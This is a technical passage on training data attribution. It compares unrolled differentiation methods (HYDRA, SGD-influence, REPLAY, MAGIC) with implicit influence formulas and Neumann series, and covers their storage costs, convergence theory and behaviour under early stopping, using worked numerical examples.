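A program can evaluate the sum in either direction. Forward accumulation applies the recursion in training order and can run while the model trains. For one example, it needs one Hessian-vector product per step and a few extra vectors the size of the model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that computing time then grows in proportion to the length of training, while memory stays constant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) had already used the same recursion in *HYDRA*, although Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues believe they were the first to compute the response efficiently in this way.

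Once r(T) is known, a dot product predicts the example's effect on any output. But each example needs its own response vector and Hessian-vector products. For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the responses alone take up 2 terabytes at four bytes per number, and the program has to update all of them at every step.

Reverse accumulation starts from one measured output, or query, and scores all the examples together:

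1. Set u to the gradient of the query with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go to the last training step. For each example in its batch, add −(η(t)/B) g(t)·u to that example's score, where g(t) is the example's own gradient.
3. Replace u with M(t)u.
4. Move back one step and repeat until the start of training.

In the calibration fit, the backward calculation for the prediction at x = 0.3 starts with u = (1, 0.3). The third step adds 2.82 to the suspect reading's score. When the calculation reaches the first step, u is (0.25, 0.297), and that step adds 1.12. The total, 3.94, equals the dot product of the forward response (3.74, 0.670) with (1, 0.3).

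Reverse accumulation is difficult because it needs θ(t) at every step, in the reverse of the order training produces them. Ordinary automatic differentiation would also store the intermediate results of every operation within each step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits. Working step by step avoids most of this storage, because the program can recompute the operations within a step from its starting state, but it still needs all T states.

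### Momentum and Adam

Many optimisers carry more than the parameters from one step to the next. SGD with momentum keeps a running total v of past gradients, multiplies it by a constant p at each step and adds the new gradient. The recursion then needs a second vector, q = dv/dε:

q(t+1) = p q(t) + H(t) r(t) + (c(t)/B) g(t), and r(t+1) = r(t) − η(t) q(t+1).

Using an example once now changes the parameters over many steps. If p = 0.9 and we ignore curvature, these changes add up to ten times the first one.

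Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each example changes the denominator, so it also affects how far the model moves in response to other examples. The optimiser state consists of three vectors the size of the model, and the same forward and reverse procedures apply to this larger state. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so implementations add a small constant under the root. Quirke and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ and describe the setting as sensitive.

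### Shorter runs and missing Hessians

SGD-influence uses reverse accumulation and stores the batch, learning rate and parameters of every training step. After training, it retraces the steps backwards using Hessian-vector products, which takes time proportional to the number of steps, the batch size and the time for one gradient. Hara and colleagues also prove bounds on the estimator's error.

In their largest tests, Hara and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. With 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and batches of 64, this produces 12,500 sets of parameters to store, which would take about 500 gigabytes for a network with 10 million parameters. They therefore also tried retracing only the last epoch, which reduces the number of sets to 625. In the notation used earlier, W is then one epoch. Every example still gets a score, but the score leaves out the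 example's first 19 uses.

They judged the shortcut by removing the examples that seemed most harmful and retraining. The shortcut reduced test error about as well as the full method. In the main experiment, however, retraining used all the data for the first 19 epochs and dropped the selected examples only in the 20th and last. This design favors the shortcut because it doesn't test the effects that the shortcut ignores.

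HYDRA covers the whole training run but sets the Hessian of the data loss to zero. That leaves only the shrinkage from weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on large parameters, so M(t) becomes (1 − η(t)λ)I. The response is then a weighted sum of the example's gradients during training, and computing it requires no Hessian-vector products. For 20,000 examples and a network with 176,122 parameters, this cut the time for one epoch from 49 hours to about 3 minutes. It does not reduce memory use, because the program still stores a vector for every example it tracks.

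In the three-step calibration fit, which has no weight decay, dropping the Hessian gives a response of (6.74, 0.674) instead of (3.74, 0.670). The intercept's response is 80% too large, but the slope's is almost right because its curvature is tiny. With weight decay and long training near a minimum, the HYDRA recursion converges to −g/(Nλ). This is the implicit formula with every eigenvalue of the Hessian replaced by λ, so it scales steep and flat directions equally.

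The rankings can nevertheless stay close to those of the exact recursion. Chen, Li and colleagues followed 500 clothing images through 200 epochs of training a small convolutional network. After 100 epochs, HYDRA's ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from the full recursion, compared with 0.820 for influence functions. These correlations measure agreement with unrolled differentiation, so they provide little evidence of how well either method predicts the results of retraining.

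### Rebuilding states instead of storing them

REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the Hessian and saves storage by rerunning parts of training. If the program has state 100, it can recover state 103 by repeating three training steps. Training must be deterministic, so the program has to fix the data order, any random changes to the images, and all other sources of randomness.

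The simplest version saves every other state and recomputes the rest, which halves the storage and adds T/2 training steps. REPLAY applies the idea at several levels:

1. Divide the run into k segments and save the state at the start of each.
2. Take the last segment, replay it, and divide it into k smaller segments in the same way.
3. Continue until k consecutive states are in memory, and carry out reverse accumulation through them.
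4. Delete those states, go to the segment before them and repeat.

For a run of T training steps, the program uses log_k T levels and stores at most k states per level, or k log_k T in all. Each level takes about one run's worth of training steps. For a run of 4,096 steps, k = 16 gives three levels and at most 48 stored states. Using k = 2 lowers the maximum to 24 states but raises the computation from about three runs' worth of steps to about twelve.

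For a fixed k, compute is O(T log T) and storage is O(log T), the same orders that Quirke and colleagues give. Bergson also offers a scheme with O(T) compute and O(√T) disk space and memory. One way to get these orders is to save every √T-th state and replay each interval once, which for 4,096 steps means 64 saved states and 64 more in memory. REPLAY also achieves them with k = √T, because it then has only two levels.

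| Method | Results from one calculation | Storage | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward accumulation | One example, any query | A few vectors | Order T |
| Forward accumulation for all examples | All N examples, any query | Order N vectors | Order NT |
| HYDRA for all examples | All N examples, any query | Order N vectors | Order NT, without Hessian-vector products |
| SGD-influence | All examples, one query | T states | Order T |
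| REPLAY | All examples, one query | k log_k T states | Order T log_k T |
| Bergson's alternative | All examples, one query | Order √T states | Order T |

An older way to avoid storing states was to run the optimiser backwards from its final state. Engstrom and colleagues rejected this because ordinary SGD is not reversible and because reversal causes numerical precision problems.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY to compute the exact derivative of one query with respect to every training example's weight, for a single training run. For ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, a query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, about three to five times as long as training the model. Differentiating a step that already contains a gradient takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The measured time therefore allows for few repeated replays, so the program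 probably kept many checkpoints and used few levels.

Exact derivatives are not always useful. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training programs, the derivatives were often infinite or uninformative. They had to modify the networks, for example by widening the layers, moving the normalisation layers and scaling down the final output. The versions best suited to differentiation were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler remedy: train normally for a few hundred steps and start the differentiation from there. The scores then leave out anything the model learned from those early steps.

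Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues have since applied MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. They trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters, so the states were much smaller.

### Many queries at once

MAGIC needs a separate reverse calculation for each query. At 15 minutes per calculation, 1,000 test images would take more than ten days on one processor. Ilyas and Engstrom report that for a single query, MAGIC is 20 to 100 times faster than EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection. Those two methods take roughly the same time however many queries there are, so MAGIC's advantage disappears between 20 and 100 queries.

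*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of reverse calculations by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so if u starts as a weighted sum of several query gradients, the result is the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If Y is the matrix with one row of scores per query, each replay computes one chosen weighted sum of the rows of Y.

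With fewer replays than queries, the method has to estimate the individual rows. It projects each row onto the space spanned by the measured combinations, which requires the dot product of every unknown row with each measurement. For each measurement, one forward accumulation treats the measured scores as weights on the training examples and computes the resulting change in the parameters. The dot product of this change with each query's gradient gives the required value for that query's row. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues describe their algorithms as adding no overhead, but each replay needs this additional forward pass.

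They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE (Metagradient Approximation by Gram Eigendirections) starts with the directions in which the query gradients are largest, to keep the total squared error in Y small. Queries with large influence scores dominate that error, whereas the LDS weights all queries equally. SPELL (Spherical Estimation for the Linear datamodeling score at Low budgets) therefore rescales the queries using each row's length, estimated from earlier measurements. SPELL follows MAGE for at least the first ten replays because those estimates are unreliable at the start.

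Using fewer replays makes the estimates considerably less accurate. With 100 replays for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, SPELL had an LDS of 0.45 for removals of 1% of the data, compared with 0.91 for 500 separate replays. MAGE scored 0.34, even though its estimate of Y had a relative error of only 16%.

### What depends on the training path

Unlike the implicit formula, the recursion includes the order of the data, the learning rate of each step and the state of the optimiser. Suppose the suspect reading occurs in only one of the three calibration batches. The response is (1.00, 0.396) if it is in the first batch and (3.06, 0.306) if it is in the last. The effect on the intercept is about three times larger when the reading comes last, because later steps quickly erase changes to the intercept. The effect on the slope is smaller, because the line already fits the reading better by then.

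The learning-rate schedule also affects the unrolled derivative. If a reading is used only in the last step, reducing that step's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the response to the reading ten times smaller, whereas in the implicit formula the learning rate cancels. Engstrom and colleagues point out that implicit methods can differentiate with respect to weight decay, which is part of the loss, but not with respect to the learning rate. They used REPLAY to tune a schedule for CIFAR-10, starting from a constant rate. After 50 updates, the schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search.

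Unrolling also handles training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Suppose the laboratory follows its three training steps with 100 more on clean pairs of readings. The suspect reading's effect on the intercept disappears, but 61% of its effect on the slope remains, a response of 0.41. The implicit formula for the second stage gives zero, because the reading is not in that stage's loss. Applying the formula to the pooled data from both stages assumes that the final parameters minimise the combined loss. Bae and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when later training makes the model forget earlier data.

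Unrolled differentiation requires access to the training run. Developers of open-weight models often release only the final parameters, and Quirke and colleagues note that users can then unroll only the fine-tuning they do themselves. Each estimate also applies to only one set of initial parameters and one data order. Predicting the average result of retraining with new random choices requires averaging estimates over several runs, each of which must be trained and differentiated separately.

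## When do the two methods give the same answer?

Unrolled and implicit differentiation agree in two situations. If training restarts at an optimum and uses full batches, unrolling W steps gives exactly the W-term Neumann series. If ordinary training runs long enough and settles at a local minimum, the unrolled response approaches the implicit one, except possibly in directions where the loss is flat.

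### Restarting at an optimum

Suppose training has reached an optimum and then runs W more steps of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with learning rate α. The gradient there is zero, so the parameters do not move. Every step therefore has the same Jacobian, M = I − αH, and the same push from the example, b = −(α/N) g. The unrolled recursion becomes

r(t+1) = M r(t) + b, with r(0) = 0.

The first step gives b, the second b + Mb, and the third b + Mb + M²b. After W steps,

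r(W) = (I + M + ... + M^(W−1)) b = −(1/N) × α(I + M + ... + M^(W−1)) g.

This is the implicit formula with H⁻¹ replaced by the first W terms of its Neumann series. The equality holds for any W, whether or not the series converges.

Lorraine and colleagues (2019) prove this for α = 1 by using the same parameters in every term of the general unrolled sum. They note that *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* had already shown the result. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* restates it. The 2019 theorem appears to have two misprints. It requires I plus the Hessian to be contractive, but the proof needs I minus the Hessian, and the sum in the main text is missing one term. The appendix has the correct sum, since W steps give W terms. In *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, Lorraine (2023) traces the solver to work by Liao and colleagues in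 2018 and to a more general family of algorithms by Christianson in 1998.

The condition r(0) = 0 means the starting point stays fixed when ε changes. If the starting point moved with the optimum, r(0) would already be the exact response, and further steps would leave it unchanged. With r(0) = 0, unrolling leaves out the same part of the response as the truncated series.

In the calibration example, restarting at the best fit and unrolling 100 steps with α = 0.5 therefore gives a slope response of 1.77, the same as 100 terms of the series.

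The equality also requires the solver's α to equal the training learning rate, which Lorraine and colleagues reuse in practice. If the two rates differ, the estimates have the same limit but differ at any finite W. The training steps must also use full batches. Lorraine and colleagues call their result "Neumann-SGD", but their update uses the gradient of the whole training loss. A random batch usually has a nonzero gradient at the optimum of the full loss, so SGD would move the parameters away from that optimum, and each batch would have its own Hessian.

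*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* reports that the equality holds from any starting point when the objective is quadratic in the parameters and hyperparameters jointly, which makes both the Hessian and the push b constant. When the hyperparameter is an example weight, a quadratic loss still has a constant Hessian, but the push varies because the weight multiplies a loss that depends on the parameters. In the calibration example, unrolling 100 full-batch steps from a = b = 0 gives a slope response of 2.02 instead of 1.77. The Jacobians are identical in the two calculations, so the difference comes from g, which is larger early in training because the line is then further from the suspect reading.

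### One step and the identity matrix

For W = 1, the series has a single term, and the estimate is −(α/N) g. This replaces the inverse Hessian with α times the identity matrix, or with the identity itself when α = 1. Lorraine and colleagues list several hyperparameter-tuning methods that use the identity this way, and point out that they all amount to unrolling one step.

How much this loses depends on the task. Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 while tuning a second network that distorted the training images. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity, 94.6% with three Neumann terms and 94.7% with three unrolled steps. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* likewise reports that one term often works surprisingly well and that three to five terms give a moderate improvement. In the calibration example, by contrast, the predicted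 change in the output at x = 0.3 from removing the suspect reading is −0.23 with one term and α = 0.5, but −1.8 with the full formula.

### Reusing one Jacobian or storing several

Training never stops exactly at an optimum, so the Jacobian differs slightly across the last W steps. Neumann backpropagation evaluates the Jacobian and the push at the final parameters and uses them W times. Truncated backpropagation evaluates them at the parameters training visited at each step, so it multiplies W different Jacobians and, unlike Neumann backpropagation, needs the earlier parameters.

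A loss with one parameter shows how the results differ. Let the average loss be θ²/2 + θ⁴/4. Its minimum is at θ = 0, and its curvature is 1 + 3θ². To isolate the effect of the Jacobians, suppose g/N equals −1 everywhere. The exact response at the minimum is then 1. With α = 0.25, each step has Jacobian 0.75 − 0.75θ² and push 0.25.

Starting from θ = 1, the first three steps lead to 0.5, 0.344 and 0.248. Truncated backpropagation through these steps uses the Jacobians at 0.344 and 0.5, which are 0.661 and 0.563:

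0.25 × (1 + 0.661 + 0.661 × 0.563) = 0.508.

Neumann backpropagation uses only the Jacobian at the final point, 0.704:

0.25 × (1 + 0.704 + 0.704²) = 0.550.

| Training steps run | Final θ | Truncated backpropagation, W = 3 | Neumann backpropagation, three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.508 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.577 | 0.578 |
| At the minimum | 0 | 0.578 | 0.578 |

After three steps, the unrolled estimate of 0.508 is the exact derivative of the trained parameter, because the window covers the whole run. The Neumann estimate is 8% higher because it applies the final, lower curvature to earlier steps. After ten steps the two methods almost agree, but both are still 42% below the exact response, so their agreement is not evidence that W is large enough.

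### The limit of long training

Real training starts at random parameters, uses mini-batches and usually has a non-convex loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a result for this case. They consider an SGD run that converges to a local minimum, or to a connected valley of minima, and follow the parameters and the response together. Under six assumptions, the response approaches, with probability 1, the set of vectors

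−(1/N) H⁺ g + n, where Hn = 0.

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero, so it exists even when H has no inverse. The vector n lies in the null space of H, which consists of the directions where the loss has no curvature. (In the original, a positive ε means less weight on the example, so the sign is reversed. The published formula also omits the factor 1/N that the update rule implies.)

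The proof first replaces SGD by a continuous process. As the learning rate falls, the noise from random batches averages out, and the recursion increasingly follows the equations

dθ/ds = −∇L(θ) and dr/ds = −H(θ) r − (1/N) g(θ),

where s is the sum of the learning rates so far. The first equation is gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. Near the minimum, H and g are almost constant. In a direction with curvature σ, the example's push and the pull of the curvature balance, as in the fixed-point derivation, when the response is −1/(Nσ) times the component of g in that direction. This is the implicit formula.

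H and g still change slightly as the parameters settle, which the proof treats as a disturbance that fades over time. The pull has at least a fixed strength in every curved direction, so a small enough disturbance causes only a small error. Finally, the proof shows that SGD stays close to the continuous process over any interval of s of fixed length, and that the gap between them goes to zero as the interval starts later.

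### What the theorem assumes

The assumptions, with the labels that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, are as follows.

- A1: The Hessian of the average loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded, and they change at a limited rate as the parameters change. Squared error violates the bound if the parameters can be arbitrarily large, but A3 rules that out along the training path, which should be enough.
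- A2: The learning rates are positive, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/t qualifies. The infinite sum lets training travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the batch noise die out. A constant learning rate does not qualify.
- A3: The parameters and the response both stay bounded throughout training. This is a strong thing to assume about the response, since growing without limit is one of the main ways unrolling can fail.
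- A4: At every local minimum, g has no component in the flat directions. Otherwise the example would keep pushing the response in a direction where no curvature pulls it back, and the response would grow forever.
- A5: The nonzero eigenvalues of H at the minima all stay above some positive number, which keeps the pseudoinverse bounded.
- A6: Near the minima, gradient flow converges uniformly, and fast enough that its distance from the end point, added up over time, is finite. The loss θ²/2 satisfies this because the distance shrinks exponentially. The loss θ⁴/4 does not, because the distance shrinks only like 1/√s.

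Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider A6 the most substantial technical assumption. A4 holds automatically when the flat direction comes from a symmetry that the example's loss shares with the average loss. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. Every example's loss is therefore flat along the direction of this rescaling, so g has no component in that direction.

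### Why the loss need not be convex

Textbook derivations assume convexity to guarantee a single minimum with an invertible Hessian. The theorem needs neither, because it only concerns behavior near the minimum that a run reaches. Negative curvature earlier in training can magnify the response for a while, but once the parameters settle, the pull toward the minimum in the curved directions gradually erases the earlier response.

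Even the classical derivation does not require convexity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the implicit function theorem applies at any strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian and describes how that minimum moves. Their own theorem adds the connection to SGD and also covers minima that form a valley.

The result depends on the run ending at a local minimum. The first three assumptions guarantee only that SGD converges to points where the gradient is zero, which can include saddle points, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the response diverges at a saddle point, since a tiny change in an example's weight could then have a large effect on the final parameters. Runs with different random seeds can also reach different minima, each with its own H and g, so the theorem does not give a single response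 for all runs.

### Flat directions and the training path

Large networks usually have more parameters than they need to fit the data, so their minima form valleys. The implicit method then has no unique answer, because adding any vector in the null space of H to one solution of Hr = −g/N gives another. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* follows the usual convention of taking the pseudoinverse solution, which is the shortest one. The Neumann series converges to the same solution if g has no component in the null space, because repeated multiplication by M never introduces one.

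Unrolling an entire training run can give a different answer. For example, a model might have parameters u and v and two training examples, with losses ½v²(1 + u) and ½v²(1 − u). The average loss is ½v², so every point with v = 0 is a minimum and u is a flat direction. Full-batch training from u = 0 and v = 1 with step size α = 0.5 halves v at each step and leaves u at 0.

If the first example gets slightly more weight, each step adds −v²/8 to the response of u, because that example's loss has a slope of v²/2 in the u direction. These terms are −1/8, −1/32, −1/128 and so on, and they add up to −1/6. No later step reverses them, because the average loss has no curvature along u. The response of v goes to zero.

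At the final parameters, however, the example's gradient is zero, so the implicit formula gives a response of zero. The example affected where in the valley training ended, but the final gradient and Hessian do not reflect this. The size of the effect depends on the training path. Starting from v = 2 gives −2/3 instead of −1/6, and lowering the learning rate to 0.1 gives about −0.13.

The theorem accounts for this with the vector n and states nothing else about it. With random batches, n may never settle on a fixed value, which is why the theorem is about approaching a set of vectors rather than a single one.

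Mlodozeniec and colleagues state without proof that n is zero throughout training for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. In these models, each example affects the loss only through a weighted sum of its inputs, so its gradient is a multiple of its input vector. If the loss is strictly convex in that sum, a direction is flat only when it is perpendicular to every input vector in the training set. The response starts at zero and each step adds only multiples of input vectors, so it never acquires a flat component and n stays at zero. The two-parameter model above behaves differently because the example's gradient has a component along u before training reaches the valley.

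### A test on concrete strength

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem by training neural networks on UCI Concrete, a small dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from eight inputs. They used both methods to predict how a measured output would change. The correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 90% late in training. It was higher with smaller learning rates, as one would expect from a proof that compares SGD with gradient flow.

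The flat component has no effect on the prediction if the output's gradient is perpendicular to it. Only a tiny part of the gradient lay in the null space of the Hessian. This is encouraging but doesn't quite show that the flat component is negligible, because a large flat component could still make a difference when multiplied by a small gradient. The high correlation makes that less likely here.

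Like the HYDRA comparison, this experiment tests whether the estimators agree with each other, not whether they match the results of retraining. A correlation also would not reveal a constant difference in scale. The listed training settings include momentum of 0.9 and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, and the theorem covers neither. The networks were small, with at most three hidden layers of 128 units, and were trained for 580 steps. The close agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but it may not carry over to large models.

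### No rate for a finite run

The theorem gives no estimate of how close the two responses are after T steps. Its proof contains a term that shrinks like e^(−μs), where μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and s is again the sum of the learning rates. The proof also requires the disturbance from the moving parameters and the noise from SGD to vanish, but it gives no rate for either.

Even the exponential term can shrink very slowly. The slope direction in the calibration example has curvature 0.01, so reducing a displacement to 1% of its size requires learning rates that add up to about 460. A constant rate of 0.5 does this in 919 steps but violates A2. Rates of t^(−0.6) and 1/t both satisfy A2, but the first takes nearly half a million steps and the second would take about 10²⁰⁰.

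## How does stopping training early change each estimate?

When training stops short of a minimum, an example's effect has two reasonable definitions. The first compares the best fit to all the data with the best fit without the example. The second compares the model after T steps with a model that starts from the same parameters and trains for T steps without the example. If the loss has a single minimum, the two definitions agree in the limit of long training, but they can differ greatly for a short run.

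After 100 full-batch steps from zero with α = 0.5, the laboratory's calibration line predicts 7.27 at x = 0.3, whereas the best fit predicts 10. Repeating the 100 steps without the suspect reading gives 6.10, a change of −1.18. Removing the same reading changes the best fit's prediction by −2.

The implicit formula, evaluated at the optimum, estimates the change between optima. Unrolled differentiation gives the exact derivative of the stopped run. The two estimates here are −1.80 and −1.10, each a little short of its own target. Bae and colleagues (2024) use this contrast to motivate unrolling. A short run makes most of its progress in steep directions, so a training example should have less influence in flat directions.

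The stopped-run definition is usually the relevant one for explaining a model that someone uses. Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, use it for leave-one-out testing, which removes each example in turn and measures the error on it. A statistical result also supports this definition. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove for high-dimensional least squares that leave-one-out errors at the same step track the true prediction error along the whole training path. Generalised cross-validation, a popular shortcut that corrects the training error with a formula, does not track the true prediction error in this way.

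When training stops early, the effect of removing an example also depends on whether the remaining total loss is divided by 20 or 19. The figure of −1.18 comes from dividing by 20, as the definition of ε implies. Dividing by 19 leaves the optimum unchanged but makes every gradient about 5% larger, as a higher learning rate would, and the change becomes −1.13. The choice still matters for larger datasets, since its effect and the influence itself both shrink like 1/N. The derivation below divides by N.

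### The response on a quadratic loss

Let e₀ be the starting parameters minus the optimum, and run full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate α. On a quadratic loss M is constant, so the distance from the optimum after t steps is M^t e₀. If the example's own loss is quadratic with Hessian H_m, and g is its gradient at the optimum, its gradient at step t is

g + H_m M^t e₀.

The unrolled recursion is therefore

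r(t+1) = M r(t) − (α/N)(g + H_m M^t e₀), with r(0) = 0.

Substituting the recursion into itself gives

r(T) = −(α/N) Σ M^(T−1−t) (g + H_m M^t e₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The terms in g form the same finite geometric series as in the truncated Neumann sum, and they add up to (I − M^T)H⁻¹g after multiplication by α. The result is

r(T) = −(1/N) [ (I − M^T)H⁻¹ g + α Σ M^(T−1−t) H_m M^t e₀ ].

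The term in g is a damped version of the implicit response, with the flat directions shrunk most.

The sum containing e₀ is a path-dependent term. It arises because the example's gradient changes as the model trains, so the example pushed differently at the start than it would at the optimum. Each summand contains T − 1 factors of M in total, some before H_m and some after it. The length of the whole sum is therefore at most

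α T ρ^(T−1) ‖H_m‖ ‖e₀‖.

The factor T grows while ρ^(T−1) shrinks, so this bound rises until T is about 1/(1 − ρ) and then falls towards zero. With a contraction factor of ρ = 0.995, it peaks at about 200 steps.

The path term is zero if training starts at the optimum, in which case W unrolled steps match W series terms exactly. It is also zero if the perturbation leaves the curvature unchanged, such as changing a reading's recorded value in linear regression. For the calibration line, it explains the difference between the unrolled slope response of 2.02 and the series value of 1.77.

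*The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) derives a related identity for a broad class of first-order methods on quadratic losses. The derivation assumes that the Hessian commutes with its derivative, which here means that H and H_m commute. The formula above doesn't need that assumption, but it holds only for plain gradient descent.

### One dimension, with numbers

Take a model with one parameter, average curvature h = 0.01 and α = 0.5, so that M = 0.995. Let the example have gradient g = 1 at the optimum and curvature h_m = 1. (An example can have 100 times the average curvature only if the dataset has at least 100 examples, assuming none has negative curvature.) The bracket in the formula becomes

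100 (1 − 0.995^T) + 0.5 T × 0.995^(T−1) × e₀.

As T grows, it approaches 100, the value the implicit formula gives at the optimum. The table shows the damped part and the complete bracket for three starting points.

| Steps T | Damped part | Bracket, e₀ = 1 | Bracket, e₀ = −1 | Bracket, e₀ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 70 | 9 | −21 |
| 200 | 63 | 100 | 26 | −10 |
| 400 | 87 | 114 | 59 | 32 |
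| 500 | 92 | 112 | 71 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 103 | 96 | 93 |
| Limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At T = 200, the bracket for e₀ = 1 is 63.3 + 36.9, or about 100, which matches the limit only by coincidence. The bracket rises to 114 at step 400 and is still 112 at step 500. Doubling the training from 200 to 400 steps therefore moves the response further from its value at the optimum, even though the parameter itself gets steadily closer to the optimum. Since the response in a flat direction can exceed its limit, stopping early tends to reduce influence there but doesn't always do so.

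Starting on the other side of the optimum, at e₀ = −1, gives a response of 26 at step 200. The example's initial gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, so it has almost no effect in the early steps. From e₀ = −2, the initial gradient is −1, the negative of its final value. The response has the opposite sign from its limit for the first 251 steps, and its distance from that limit grows from 100 to about 121 before it starts to shrink.

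Scieur and colleagues call such an early rise in the derivative's error the curse of unrolling. They observed it in ridge regression on a breast-cancer dataset. According to their analysis, large steps eventually lead to faster convergence but can cause a long initial phase in which the error grows.

A small step size does not guarantee that the error in an influence estimate falls from the start. Scieur and colleagues prove that their error bound does so when the step size is below √2/L, but only if the hyperparameter has no effect on the gradient at the initial parameters. When the hyperparameter is an example's weight, this means that the example's gradient is zero there. Real training examples rarely meet this condition, but the column for e₀ = −1 does, and its error falls steadily.

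In one dimension, the path term is at most about 0.37 × h_m e₀/h, and the implicit answer is g/h. Their relative size therefore depends on how much the example's gradient changed during training compared with how much is left at the end. If the final model fits an example almost perfectly, g is close to zero and the path term can make up most of the response. The implicit formula then gives the example almost no influence, although the stopped model may depend on it considerably.

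Differentiating through only the later steps reduces the path term. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) recommend this in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* when the aim is the derivative at the optimum. In the example with e₀ = 1 and T = 500, keeping only the last 400 steps lowers the bracket from 112, the true value for the stopped run, to 103, which is closer to the optimum's value of 100. With e₀ = −1, it lowers the bracket from 71 to 70, which is slightly further from both the stopped run's true value and the optimum's.

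Mehmood and colleagues suggest using the saved computation for more training. If differentiating a step takes three times as much computation as running it, leaving out 100 of 500 differentiated steps frees enough computation for 300 extra training steps. Training for 800 steps and differentiating through the last 400 gives 90 for e₀ = 1 and 83 for e₀ = −1, both closer to 100 than the original 112 and 71. The extra training also changes the model, so this approach suits hyperparameter tuning better than explaining a model that has already finished training.

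### Matching the length of the series to the training run

If the solver uses the training learning rate, a Neumann series with J = T terms reproduces the damped part of the response exactly. If the solver uses a different step size α, the matching J is the one that makes αJ equal to s, the sum of the learning rates over the training run. In a direction with curvature σ, both procedures then omit a fraction close to e^(−sσ), provided that each step size is small compared with 1/σ. For larger σ, both omitted fractions are usually negligible.

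In the one-dimensional example, 200 training steps at a learning rate of 0.5 add up to 100, and the damped part is 63.3. A series with α = 1 and 100 terms gives 63.4, and one with α = 0.1 and 1,000 terms gives 63.2. The rule also covers learning-rate schedules, because this approximation depends only on the sum of the learning rates.

In general, no choice of J accounts for the path term. At T = 200, the matched series gives 63 for both e₀ = 1 and e₀ = −1, while the true brackets are 100 and 26. A longer series could happen to give 100, but it would give 100 for e₀ = −1 too, where the true bracket is 26. For e₀ = −2, the true bracket is negative, so every series has the wrong sign, because a truncated series applied to a positive gradient is always positive here.

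The method Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024 derives its damped formula by treating average gradients and Hessians as constant within a segment of training. With a single segment, that assumption removes the path term. More segments can recover part of it, because the average gradient may then differ between early and late training.

### Evaluating the formula at unfinished parameters

So far g has been the example's gradient at the optimum, which a short run never reaches. In practice, people evaluate both g and H at the final parameters. On a quadratic loss H is the same everywhere, but the gradient becomes g + H_m M^T e₀, and the implicit formula gives

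−(1/N) H⁻¹ (g + H_m M^T e₀).

The extra term is separate from the damping and the path term. It has no factor of T, but it contains H⁻¹, so it can be large in flat directions. At T = 200 and e₀ = 1, the one-dimensional bracket becomes 137, although the values for the stopped run and the optimum are both about 100. For e₀ = −1, it is 63, compared with 26 for the stopped run. On a non-quadratic loss, evaluating the Hessian at the stopped parameters instead of the optimum adds another error.

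Applying the matched series to the final gradient instead gives 87 and 40. These values estimate the stopped run better than the full inverse does, because the series at least includes the damping. The calibration line allows a similar comparison. Unless marked otherwise in the table, "formula" means the implicit formula without its full-gradient term, which the next paragraph explains.

| Calculation for the suspect reading | Predicted or actual change at x = 0.3 |
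|---|---|
| Retraining to the minimum | −2.00 |
| Formula at the minimum | −1.80 |
| Formula at step 100 | −1.98 |
| Retraining for the same 100 steps | −1.18 |
| Unrolling through the 100 steps | −1.10 |
| 100-term series at step 100 | −1.08 |
| Formula at step 100, with full gradient | +0.74 |

The last row uses a version of the formula, common in work on cross-validation, that multiplies the inverse Hessian by the gradient over all the remaining examples. At an optimum this makes no difference, because the full-data gradient is zero. At step 100 that gradient is not zero, so the estimate also includes the large change in the line that more training would bring. The estimate then has the wrong sign and is less accurate than predicting no change.

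Luo and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of logistic regression with 20 inputs. During the early iterations of gradient descent, this formula and a similar one based on one Newton step had larger errors than assuming that removing an example changes nothing. (A Newton step jumps to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation.) With mini-batches, both formulas were still highly inaccurate after 1,000 steps.

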